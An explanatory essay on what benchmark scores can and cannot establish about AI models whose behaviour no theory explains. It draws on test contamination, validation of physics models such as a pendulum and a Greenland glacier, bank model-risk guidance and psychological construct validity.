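# What benchmark results can show about AI models that no theory explains

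## What a model, a theory, a benchmark and validity are

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The items may be photographs to label or several thousand exam questions. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and customers, investors and officials read them as evidence of what the model can do. The scores can also have legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025).

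Scores matter this much partly because there is little other evidence. An engineer can use mechanics to calculate how a bridge will behave in a storm, and can test a few predictions to check the calculation. A large language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text, and no comparable theory yet lets anyone calculate what it will do with a new question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why their models gain new capabilities and behave as they do, and benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. What can a test score establish about a system whose behaviour no theory explains?

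### Models with a theory behind them, and models without

An explanatory theory is an account of why a system behaves as it does, from which people can derive how the system will behave in untested conditions. For example, astronomers can use Newton's theory of gravitation to calculate the path of a comet they first saw last week.

A classical model takes its equations or structure from a stated theory of the thing it models. For example, numerical weather prediction, the traditional method of computer forecasting, starts from differential equations that govern the atmosphere. *Physics-Assisted and Topology-Informed Deep Learning for Weather Prediction* (2025) describes these equations as tracing changes in the weather to advection (moving air carrying heat and moisture) and to exchanges between the Earth and the atmosphere, which involve radiation, clouds and small-scale turbulence. The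 European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a model of this kind, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The same physics holds in a storm unlike any on record, so forecasters have some reason to trust the model there before they have tested it. However, the model has to approximate clouds and eddies too small for its grid, so they don't have reason to trust it completely.

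An opaque model is one whose code and parameters people can read but whose behaviour nobody can currently derive or explain from them. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which ECMWF put into operation alongside the IFS on 25 February 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). The AIFS is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure adjusts the numerical settings of these steps, called parameters or weights, until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples. ECMWF trained the AIFS on reconstructions of the world's weather since 1979. It takes its starting conditions from the IFS, then forecasts from the statistical patterns it has learned instead of solving physical equations. Although it is opaque, it beats the best physics-based models on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, by up to 20%.

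### Two things that "no theory" can mean

People sometimes say that language models and neural weather models have no theory behind them. This can mean that the builders did not work from a theory of the model's subject matter, or that nobody has a theory of how the model itself behaves.

A humble example pulls the two apart. Suppose an estate agent fits a straight line to past sales, so that the predicted price is a fixed sum plus so much per square metre. The agent has used no economic theory of housing. Yet anyone can derive what the line will predict for a flat of any size, including sizes that never occurred in the sales records, and can see why. (Whether a flat of that size will in fact fetch the price is another matter. A theory of the model settles what the model will do, and leaves open whether the world will agree.)

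The situation is nearly the reverse with a neural weather model. Meteorologists have a theory of the weather, but the developers did not build the network from it, and meteorologists have no theory of the network itself. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, studied Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast. They write that how such models compute their forecasts is largely unknown, and that there are few guarantees the models obey the laws of physics. A physicist can still check a forecast against those laws and, if a mass of air vanishes in it, call it wrong without knowing how the network produced it.

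There is usually neither kind of theory for a large language model. Some subjects, such as arithmetic and chess, are well understood. But when someone asks for advice on a difficult letter, nobody can use a theory to derive the right reply or to predict which reply the model will give. An examiner can therefore only compare the model's answers with an answer key or with other people's judgement.

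### Why a network that anyone can read may still be opaque

Nothing about a neural network's learning process is hidden, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Researchers with access to a network can record every weight, every intermediate value and every step of training. Few sciences allow such complete measurement. The word "opaque" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that something is out of sight. Simon and colleagues avoid the word "opacity" and attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to their complexity. Their disagreement with those who call networks opaque is mostly verbal. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes neural networks as "structurally transparent", though their inner workings elude understanding.

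*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, by the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022), explains why someone can read a neural network's numbers without understanding them, by contrasting the network with an ordinary linear regression, the general form of the estate agent's line. Each number in the regression has a meaning in terms of the thing modelled. If the coefficient on floor area is 2,000, each extra square metre adds 2,000 to the predicted price, whatever the other coefficients are. A weight in a neural network has no such meaning, because it multiplies one intermediate value, which feeds into many others, and its effect on the output depends on the input and on many other weights. The full formula is exact, and a computer can evaluate it, but in general no one can translate it into statements about houses, weather or whatever else the network models.

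Duede draws here on Kathleen Creel, another philosopher, who separates several levels at which a program may be transparent. A person can state the high-level rules that an ordinary program uses to turn inputs into outputs, because a programmer chose them. In a deep neural network, training produced the rules, and no one knows what they are, so no one knows how the weights carry them out either. Paul Humphreys's older notion of *epistemic opacity* describes the same problem from the user's position. He calls a process opaque when a scientist cannot know all the factors that bear on whether its results justify a claim. This definition is useful for thinking about tests because it ties opacity to the claims people want to make rather than to how many numbers they can print out.

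GraphCast illustrates this difficulty and shows that it can be partly overcome. The model has 36.7 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model. MacMillan and Ouellette studied it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's internal values as sums of a few recurring patterns. One version had 4,096 patterns to choose from and used at most 32 at a time. One pattern tracked tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48 and followed individual hurricanes across the map. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector catches more of the storms and raises fewer false alarms. The best single neuron, meaning one of the model's individual internal values, scored 0.01 on the same test, hardly better than chance. The forecast storm grew stronger when the researchers amplified the cyclone pattern and weaker when they damped it.

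So the information was in the network, but spread over many neurons in a way that inspecting them one by one would not have revealed. This is real progress, and it is why the definition of an opaque model includes "at present". But knowing how GraphCast represents cyclones is far from having a theory of the model, and it does not let anyone predict where the forecasts will go wrong.

We have some mathematics of AI models even though we have no theory that explains them. Mathematicians have proved that large enough neural networks can approximate very broad classes of functions, and classical learning theory helps to explain why more data usually improves results. Simon and colleagues believe that a fuller theory, which they call *learning mechanics*, is emerging. They point to regularities such as scaling laws, which relate a network's average error to its size and the amount of its training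 data, but they concede that no unified framework yet explains why or how networks do what they do. The theory they foresee is deliberately coarse and would describe aggregate quantities, as statistical mechanics describes the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Such a theory could predict a model's average error very well without showing whether the model can handle, say, geometry problems with misleading diagrams.

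### What a benchmark consists of

When no theory explains a model, people test it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a benchmark into four components: a learning problem, a dataset with one part for training and another for evaluation, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The learning problem is to identify the digit in each image, and the score is the share of evaluation images that a model labels correctly. Current methods reach about 99.87%, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

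Developers once built models specially for MNIST, but they often test language models on benchmarks the models were not built for. MMLU, a widely quoted example, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, which developers give to a model that has already learned from a large part of the internet.

That change weakens the method's oldest safeguard, which is keeping evaluation data apart from training data. Researchers separate the two because a model could otherwise score well by storing the answers. A model that had memorised every MNIST test image could get full marks and still fail to read new handwritten digits. The separation is hard to guarantee when the training data is the web. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat. For example, somebody posts an exam question with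 its solution on a forum, and months later a developer's software collects the page. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems compares the result to an exam in which a worse student has crammed better. The examiner sees the marks but does not know what either student had read.

### From narrow tasks to broad claims

The people who made benchmarks central to the field wanted to rein in large claims. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the speech-recognition pioneer, tells much of the story. In the 1960s John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, badly damaged two young fields. A committee he chaired persuaded the US government in 1966 to stop funding machine translation. Three years later he published a letter accusing speech-recognition researchers of behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". By his account, they built elaborate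 systems that did little or failed obscurely, and nobody learned anything definite from the failures. Pierce thought the engineers should wait until scientists had laid the foundations.

From 1972, Jelinek's group at IBM compared algorithms using the same training material, the same test material and a measure fixed in advance. In 1986, Charles Wayne adopted this approach for a new speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and made it a contest between research groups. It became known as the common task method. According to Liberman, its first purpose was to persuade sceptics that the programme would avoid "glamour and deceit". Some researchers complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But small improvements added up over the decades, and funders could see the progress.

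Pierce had asked for theory first. The common task method let engineers show progress without a theory because their claims were narrow. A low error rate in transcribing recorded sentences supported a claim about transcribing sentences of that sort. People who knew the job could more or less tell whether the test resembled it.

As benchmarks spread, people made broader claims about what the results showed. Machine learning researchers took up shared datasets in the late 1980s; *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits David Aha, then a graduate student, with creating the repository that made many of them available. In the ImageNet contest, held from 2010 to 2017, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many observers took this as a measure of progress in computer vision as a whole. GLUE and its successor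 SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, were introduced as evaluations of "general-purpose" language understanding.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object that this runs contrary to the purpose of the common task method. They argue that any dataset is a finite selection that particular people made for particular reasons, often based on what was easy to collect rather than on a theory of the ability in question. Calling the selection "general" does not make it so. This seems right, but a score may still carry information about something wider than the test, and Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful. How much wider a claim can be depends on the evidence.

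### The word "so"

Psychologists have long faced the same question about tests of people, and two of their terms are useful here. A construct is a property that a test is meant to measure but does not observe directly. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, but accuracy on the exercises in a particular linear algebra textbook is not, because anyone with the book and an answer key can measure it directly.

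Validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support a stated interpretation or use of a score. On this definition, a benchmark can be valid for one interpretation or use and not for another, though some philosophers treat validity as a property of the test itself. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. This result is reasonable evidence that the system can also solve textbook linear algebra. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because that claim goes further beyond what the problems test. Testers of AI models do not yet have settled methods for judging which claims a score supports. In the notice for its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US standards institute NIST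 describes consistent practices to support valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

New models often come with claims such as "The model scores 90% on a mathematics benchmark, so it can reason mathematically." The first half of this sentence reports a measurement, which others can usually repeat. The second half ascribes a construct, mathematical reasoning, to the model. The second half may well be true, and there may be other grounds for believing it, such as new theorems that the model has proved, but whether the 90% score shows it is a separate question.

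We can infer from a model's benchmark score that it can reason mathematically only if it did not see the problems, or near copies of them, during training. It must also do about as well on new problems of the same kind, and its score must not drop sharply when someone rewords a question or changes the numbers. The answer key must be correct, and the problems must require mathematical reasoning, so that a model can't reach the correct final answers by a shortcut. The problems must also cover enough of what people mean by "mathematical reasoning", which presumably includes constructing proofs and noticing when a question makes no sense, as well as producing a number. An explanatory theory of the model would let someone derive whether several of these conditions hold. Without one, we need other evidence that they do.

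## Validation against a known theory

A pendulum is simple enough to show what a theory adds to a test score. The philosophers of science Bokulich and Parker count the Newtonian pendulum among the familiar models that start from theoretical principles. The question here is how long a small weight on a one-metre string takes to swing across and back after someone pulls it slightly aside and lets go.

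### Three predictors with the same score

Gravity pulls the weight back towards its lowest point. The part of the pull that acts along the arc is proportional to the sine of the angle θ between the string and the vertical, so Newton's second law gives

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

Here θ″ is the angular acceleration, L is the length of the string and g is the strength of gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. For small angles, measured in radians, the sine is almost equal to the angle itself. Put θ in place of sin θ and the equation has a simple solution, a regular to-and-fro motion with the period

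T = 2π√(L/g)

For a pendulum with a 1 m string, the formula gives a period of 2.006 seconds. The formula does not include the mass of the weight or the width of the swing.

Replacing the sine with the angle introduces an error, which the same theory predicts. The sine is always smaller than the angle, so the real pull is weaker than in the formula and the real pendulum is slower. For moderate swings, the true period is longer by a fraction of roughly θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the widest angle the string reaches, in radians. The full equation gives a difference of about 0.2% for a swing of 10 degrees, 1.7% at 30 degrees, 7.3% at 60 and 18% at 90. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 1% can therefore use the formula up to about 23 degrees, and can calculate this limit without timing any pendulums.

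A second predictor answers "2.006 seconds" to every question. If an examiner tests it and the formula on a hundred 1 m pendulums with swings of at most 5 degrees, and marks an answer right when it falls within 1% of the measured period, both score 100%. No scoring rule could separate them on this test, because they give identical answers. On a 4 m pendulum, the formula gives 4.012 seconds, which is very nearly right, but the second predictor still gives 2.006 seconds, about half the true period.

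Varying the pendulum's length would have revealed the constant's error, but a test over a narrow range of lengths could still miss the error in a third predictor. This predictor is a straight line that starts from 2.006 seconds at 1 m and adds 1.003 seconds for each further metre. On pendulums between 0.9 and 1.1 m with small swings, its error is never more than 0.2%. At 4 m, its prediction is 25% too long.

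| Pendulum | True period | Formula | Constant | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, 5° swing | 2.007 s | 2.006 s | 2.006 s | 2.006 s |
| 1.1 m, 5° swing | 2.105 s | 2.104 s | 2.006 s | 2.106 s |
| 4 m, 5° swing | 4.014 s | 4.012 s | 2.006 s | 5.015 s |
| 1 m, 90° swing | 2.368 s | 2.006 s | 2.006 s | 2.006 s |

A wider test catches more bad predictors, but every test covers a limited range, and people usually want to use a model outside it. Their justification for trusting the formula there is mostly evidence from outside the test. Newton's mechanics has also passed tests on falling stones, tides and planets, and anyone who derives the formula from it can rely on those results too. They can also check each assumption in the derivation, such as that the string doesn't stretch, the weight is compact and air resistance is small. For the Moon, they only need to change g to about 1.62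 m/s², which gives a period of 4.94 seconds for the 1 m pendulum. If they hang the weight on a rubber band, the formula will fail, but they will know it failed because it assumes the string doesn't stretch.

So two models can have equal scores even when users have much better reason to trust one of them beyond the tested cases. The difference is easy to spot in this example because anyone can see how the constant and the straight line work and where they will go wrong. If an opaque neural network had scored 100% on the same hundred pendulums, users could not tell from the score whether it had learned something like the formula, something like the line, or just the constant, and they could not find out by looking at how it works.

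### The full procedure, on a Greenland glacier

Most models that people rely on are too complicated to check with a stopwatch and a page of algebra, as one can with a model of a pendulum. Over several decades, engineers and computational scientists have developed a routine for checking such models, called verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking whether the model represents the world well enough for a stated use.

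Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, work through validation for two kinds of model. Traditional models are deductive. Modellers derive the equations from conservation laws, such as the law that mass is neither created nor destroyed, and from the physical properties of the material. Machine learning is inductive, because the model learns relationships from data, and these need not be causal. Their example is predicting how much ice Humboldt Glacier in Greenland will lose by 2100.

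The modellers begin by stating the model's purpose, because it determines which outputs have to be right. A coastal planner needs the total loss of ice under several scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. A glaciologist studying how icebergs break off needs the thickness and speed of the ice all over the glacier, so a model that serves the planner well could be of no use to the glaciologist.

Ice in a glacier flows like a very thick liquid that becomes runnier under shear. The nonlinear Stokes equations describe this flow accurately but take a lot of computing, so modellers often use a simpler version called the shallow-shelf approximation, which assumes that the ice moves at the same speed from top to bottom. As when they replace sin θ with θ in the pendulum equation, modellers know what they have left out. They then divide the glacier into small cells and time into short steps so that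 a computer can solve the equations approximately.

Verification is the search for mistakes in the program. One common technique is the method of manufactured solutions. The modellers invent a solution, say a smoothly thinning sheet of ice, which need not resemble a real glacier because at this stage they are only checking the mathematics. They substitute it into the equations to find the conditions that would produce it, then run the program under those conditions and check whether it reproduces the sheet. Numerical analysis also tells them how fast the error should shrink as the cells get smaller. With a second-order method, halving the cell width should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only falls by half, the program may have a bug, or the cells may still be too coarse.

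Nobody has the exact solution to a realistic problem, but we can still estimate the error from the known rate of convergence. Suppose a second-order program gives an ice loss of 104 units on a coarse grid and 101 on a grid twice as fine. The coarse error should be four times the fine one, and the results differ by 3, so the errors must be about 4 and 1, which puts the exact solution of the equations near 100. This method is called Richardson extrapolation. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that verification is possible with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

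Before validation, the modellers have to estimate quantities they cannot measure. For Humboldt Glacier, the main one is the friction between the ice and the land beneath it. They calibrate the model by adjusting this friction until the simulated speed of the glacier's surface matches the measured speed. Jakeman and colleagues recommend Bayesian calibration, which yields a range of plausible friction maps with probabilities instead of a single best fit.

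To validate the model, the modellers need observations that they did not use in calibration. In the Greenland example, they check how well the model reproduces recent movement of the grounding line, where the ice leaves the bedrock and starts to float. This is a harder test than predicting velocity measurements held back from calibration, because it involves a different quantity under different conditions. The model gets it right only if the physics connecting speed and friction to the grounding line is about right. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish this from cross-validation, in which machine-learning developers estimate a model's accuracy on data that resembles its training data. The usual division of a benchmark into training and test images, as in MNIST, is much closer to cross-validation.

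The forecast itself also needs an estimate of its uncertainty. The cells have a finite size, the future temperature of the ocean is uncertain, and many friction maps fit the measurements. Modellers can deal with these sources of error by running the model many times with different plausible values and looking at the spread of the results. They have much more trouble with the possibility that the equations leave out something important, because experiments rarely cover all the conditions in which people will use the model. How much uncertainty is acceptable depends on the users. Jakeman and colleagues give the example of requiring a forecast of sea-level change to be precise to within 1% of its mean value, and add that aircraft designers may demand much more precision.

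Finally, the modellers state the domain of use, the conditions under which they are prepared to vouch for the model. They have less data for harder tasks. They can invent as many solutions as they like for verification, but they have a limited amount of data on surface speed, less on the grounding line, and none on the year 2100. This is normal, since people build such models mainly to make predictions where they have no measurements. They rely on theory for those predictions, because ice will still obey conservation of mass in 2100, even if meltwater has changed the friction beneath it by then.

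Jakeman and colleagues apply the routine to a case where a neural network takes over part of the job. Their example loosely follows a study by He and co-workers, who trained a network to imitate the shallow-shelf model. The network takes the thickness and friction of the ice and returns its velocity, fast enough that modellers can do the many runs an uncertainty estimate requires. They can still state a purpose, calibrate, and validate against the grounding line, but the biggest loss is in verification. For most neural networks there is no known rate at which the error should fall as the network grows or gets more data, and often the error stops falling because training has settled on a mediocre solution. In practice, developers only measure the error on test data that they kept apart from the training data.

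Jakeman and colleagues consider this insufficient, since one error figure does not show how the error responds to more data or a larger network. They recommend retraining with different samples and random starting points to see how much the results move. This is sensible, but retraining measures how stable the error is and doesn't explain it. He and co-workers could, however, run the shallow-shelf model for any thickness and friction they chose and see what the network should have output, a kind of check that few people who test language models have.

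### Why a good fit is not proof

In this routine, modellers need a theory to decide that the grounding line is worth checking, and if the theory is badly wrong, they may check the wrong things. Some modellers therefore describe the whole exercise as a comparison with theory. Tolk, Diallo and colleagues (2013), in *Epistemology of Modeling and Simulation*, write that we validate a simulation against a theory of the system, "not the real thing". That goes too far, because whether a real glacier's grounding line has retreated doesn't depend on anyone's theory.

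In the best-known attack on the classical routine, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that it is impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system. They used "verify" to mean showing that the model is true, which is far more than showing that a program solves its equations. They had in mind models with large consequences, such as those the US government was using to judge whether a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would be safe.

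Part of their argument is elementary logic. If a model implies that the water in a well will rise, and it does rise, that does not prove the model is true. Similarly, if someone promised to stay home if it rained, finding them at home does not prove that it is raining. Other models may imply the same observation. Two mistakes in the same model may also cancel out, often without anyone being able to tell.

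A failed prediction is hard to interpret too, because natural systems are open. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water passes through each block of rock in it. Geologists have measured this in a few places, typically on a much smaller scale than the blocks, and have to assume the rest. When the prediction fails, the fault may lie in the equations or in any of these assumptions.

Oreskes and colleagues were especially critical of calibration. Some hydrologists divided their data in two, adjusted the model to fit the first part, and checked it against the second. In principle, this is the separation that the glacier modellers want. In practice, the model usually failed the check, so the hydrologists adjusted it again until it passed, which turned the second part into calibration data as well. The resulting model fit the observations, but Oreskes and colleagues called its empirical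 adequacy "forced".

Their most telling evidence, given in an endnote, is a review of five studies in which other researchers checked the forecasts of groundwater models against what had happened years later. The review found that none of the models had predicted the future accurately, though models of this kind often match past data well. Typically, the modellers had either misunderstood the system or not foreseen a later change. Some had calibrated their models on records too short to show the range of natural conditions.

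Five studies are a small sample, and groundwater is hard to model because nearly everything that matters is out of sight. Still, all these models were based on sound physics, and that was not enough to make their predictions accurate. The pendulum formula extrapolates well because the theory fixes everything in it except the length and the strength of gravity, which anyone can measure. In a groundwater model, the theory fixes the form of the equations, but the modellers have to infer thousands of numbers from patchy data. How far a theory justifies extrapolation depends on how much of the model's behaviour it determines.

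Oreskes and colleagues thought that observations can confirm a model to a degree, more so when they are many and varied, but can never prove it. They remarked in passing that the same was no doubt true of many models in artificial intelligence. Their argument left modellers disagreeing over terminology. In a survey of ecology two years later, Rykiel (1996) found that some authors considered validation essential, some thought it impossible, and others held that a model can only be invalidated.

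### Adequate for what?

Much of this disagreement disappears if validation concerns a model's adequacy for a stated use rather than its truth. The philosopher Wendy Parker has developed this view in the most detail. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2020) argues that it is a mistake to speak of confirming a model. Modellers know from the start that a climate model is false in many respects, because they simplified it on purpose, so it makes no sense to gather evidence that it is true. Worse, people who think that a good fit has "confirmed the model" may then trust its other results, which the fit did nothing to support. Evidence can confirm the more modest hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

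Parker calls a model adequate for a purpose, in a given type of use, if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes who the users are, what method they follow and in what circumstances. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surge, the rise of the sea along a coast when a hurricane is near. The model may be adequate for predicting whether the water will pass certain danger levels within 48 hours when it is used by forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, following their normal procedure in a climate like today's. It may not be adequate for untrained users, or in a much warmer climate.

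Evidence that a model is adequate for a particular use can come from its construction or its performance. Some climate models, for example, represent the ocean as a motionless slab of water, so we know without testing them that they cannot show how ocean currents will change. Performance can provide direct evidence if people can test the model on a fair sample of the uses they have in mind, such as by comparing daily forecasts of a wind farm's output with the actual output. Testing a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor in this way would require a leak, so evaluators have to rely on indirect tests, such as how well the model predicts the spread of other substances in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there is only weak evidence for the model.

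Both kinds of evidence are harder to use with an opaque model. Unlike with the slab ocean, people can seldom tell from how a large language model is built whether it will manage a given task, so they have to rely mostly on its performance. A benchmark is nearly always an indirect test of that performance, because hardly anyone wants a model to answer benchmark questions. Physicists know why hills matter in the reactor's case, but nobody has a comparable list of the differences between test and use that will matter for a language model.

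Classical modellers do not always have a rigorous argument from their tests to their conclusions. Parker discusses a study by Haasnoot and colleagues (2014), who built a fast, simplified model to compare water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to 2100. They could not test it directly, because at most one of the climate scenarios they considered will come about. So they checked whether it put past lake levels on the right side of the thresholds where serious damage begins, and whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by amounts that experts found plausible. After a series of such checks, they judged the model adequate, but they did not explain why the checks were together enough. Parker observes that modellers often leave this step implicit.

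The approach also has a practical difficulty. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, points out that the people who produce a processed dataset are often not the people who use it. Using an example from research on microbes, Wallis argues that this separation can make adequacy for purpose a poor tool for evaluation. The difficulty looks even more serious for general-purpose AI models, because their developers cannot list everything customers will ask for and so cannot complete even the first step of the classical routine.

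### Classical models that are partly opaque

Climate models can be hard to explain even though they have a theory behind them. Like physics-based weather models, they have to approximate clouds, using rules that contain adjustable numbers. Modellers tune some of these numbers to make the simulated planet resemble the real one, for example in the balance between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it gives off. Once a model has been tuned to match that balance, the match is no longer independent evidence that the model is right.

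The parts of a climate model also interact. A model may have too much cloud in one place and an error elsewhere that compensates for it, so correcting the cloud error alone makes the overall result worse. Parker points out that evaluators often can't judge the parts separately, since a large error in one component need not count against the whole model if another component reliably offsets it. In a later handbook chapter, Parker (2024) lists opacity among the obstacles to evaluating scientific models generally. Climate scientists wrote every rule in their programs, yet they can't always trace why one model warms more than another.

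Climate scientists judge models by the purpose they are used for. Some models in CMIP6, a coordinated set of simulations from modelling centres around the world, simulated more warming than other evidence suggested was likely. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating certain other variables.

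In other cases the theories are sound, but the way a simulation combines them is not. Tolk and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Eric Winsberg, about simulations of a crack spreading through a solid. The simulation uses quantum mechanics for atoms near the crack, molecular dynamics farther out, and the mechanics of continuous solids for the rest of the material. These three theories are inconsistent with one another, so the researchers make the regions fit together by exchanging information about energy across the boundaries, using a rule of thumb that no theory supports. The simulation runs well, but anyone who relies on it is partly relying on that rule of thumb.

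Classical and opaque models therefore differ in degree. In nearly every large model, people can derive some results from theory and can find others only by running the model. A climate scientist can be confident that a simulated planet with more carbon dioxide will warm, but much less confident about rainfall over one river basin. With a large language model, people can derive far less about the behaviour that users care about.

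### How bank supervisors handle the difference

Banks use models from across this range to estimate how many borrowers will default, what a portfolio might lose in a crisis, and which payments look fraudulent. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which both supervise US banks, issued guidance (numbered SR 11-7 by the Federal Reserve) on the risks of relying on such models. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. According to OCC (2011), a sound validation process included an evaluation of conceptual soundness, ongoing monitoring, and outcomes analysis. The Federal Reserve also asked for "effective challenge", meaning that informed people with no stake in a model should look for its faults and have enough influence to get them corrected.

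On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this with new guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* defines a model as a complex quantitative method that "applies statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn data into quantitative estimates. This definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A method must therefore apply a theory to count as a model.

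The agencies kept the main elements of the older approach. To assess conceptual soundness, a bank examines a model's design, assumptions, and choice of data. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with what happened. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 of them should default. If 60 do, the bank has reason to doubt the model. A bank that knows why a model should work also has some idea of when it will stop working, for instance when interest rates move outside the range in the data. A bank that relied on past outcomes alone would learn this only after the losses had begun.

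But the agencies also allow for models whose theory is hard to assess. They write that evaluating the theoretical construction may be important for some models, while interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical for others. Interpretability measures estimate, for example, how much each piece of information about a borrower contributed to a decision. Both substitutes are reasonable when there is nothing better, but they are weaker than evaluating the theory. A bank may learn that a model relies heavily on income without learning whether it will keep working in a recession. And if two models learned from the same ten years of rising house prices, their agreement is little evidence of what will happen when prices fall.

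The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or other content, or agentic AI, which takes actions on a user's behalf. The agencies say they excluded these models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain in scope, including a neural network that only scores loan applications, even though its behaviour may be just as hard to derive. The exclusion therefore doesn't fit the view that no one can validate a model without a theory, and the agencies do not state that view. The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the agencies said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

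The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. (The title is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order published in October.) Under this framework, a bank's controls could be stronger for systems that might do more damage. The OCC notes that a simple rule-based agent with authority to make payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The framework is not binding either. The law firm Arnold & Porter reports in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Bank Use Of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the OCC acknowledges some of these systems may not fit the assumptions of traditional model risk management.

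One of those assumptions, which the glacier modellers had no need to state, is that a model stays the same after it is validated. Steptoe, another law firm, reports in its summary *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) that the framework recognises that validation at a single point in time may be insufficient for some systems. Their outputs may vary from one run to the next, or their behaviour may change when a supplier updates the model or someone rewrites its instructions. A bank that uses such a system may have to repeat its tests after each change, because it has no theory for working out which of the old results still hold.

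## The argument that leads from a score to a claim

A bank that retests its software after each update still has to decide what the new scores mean. Psychologists face a similar problem with their tests, because they cannot take a mind apart and have only partial theories of it. In *Evaluating test validity*, Shepard (2016) reviews a century of disagreement among psychologists over validity, but also sees progress. The American testing standards now contain an agreed definition, which ties validity to how scores are interpreted and used. The definition leaves open what kind of evidence and theory would be enough to support an interpretation or use, and psychologists still give three rather different answers.

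### Cronbach and Meehl: a network of laws

In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what psychologists should investigate before they publish a test. Some tests were easy to validate. If an employer picks workers by how well they move blocks around, someone can check later whether the high scorers do the job well. But there is no agreed outcome to check a test of anxiety against, and no agreed list of anxious acts to sample from. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to validate such tests.

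Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) X may measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much a painful electric shock impairs the student's thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which would be odd if it measured ambition. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that X very probably measures proneness to anxiety, as long as the current theory of anxiety can explain these correlations and doesn't predict others that they looked for and didn't find.

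They call such a theory a *nomological network*, from the Greek word for law. It consists of laws, many of them only statistical, that link constructs to one another and to things people can observe. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so psychologists will know exactly what anxiety is only when they know every law about it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that temperature began in much the same way. At first, people judged heat by touch. Mercury thermometers roughly agreed with touch but gave more regular results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Eventually the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, and by then people trusted thermometers over touch.

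If a prediction from the network fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. The psychologist can't tell which from the failure alone. The evidence may also fail to persuade psychologists who define the construct differently. If one uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the second may conclude from the same results that a test measures aggressiveness, while the first concludes that it does not.

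Psychologists rarely have a theory as orderly as the theory of heat. Denny Borsboom, a critic of the approach, wrote in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), that what psychologists call a nomological network is usually "nomological sketchwork". Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, supports the approach but complains that few researchers follow it, so that nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

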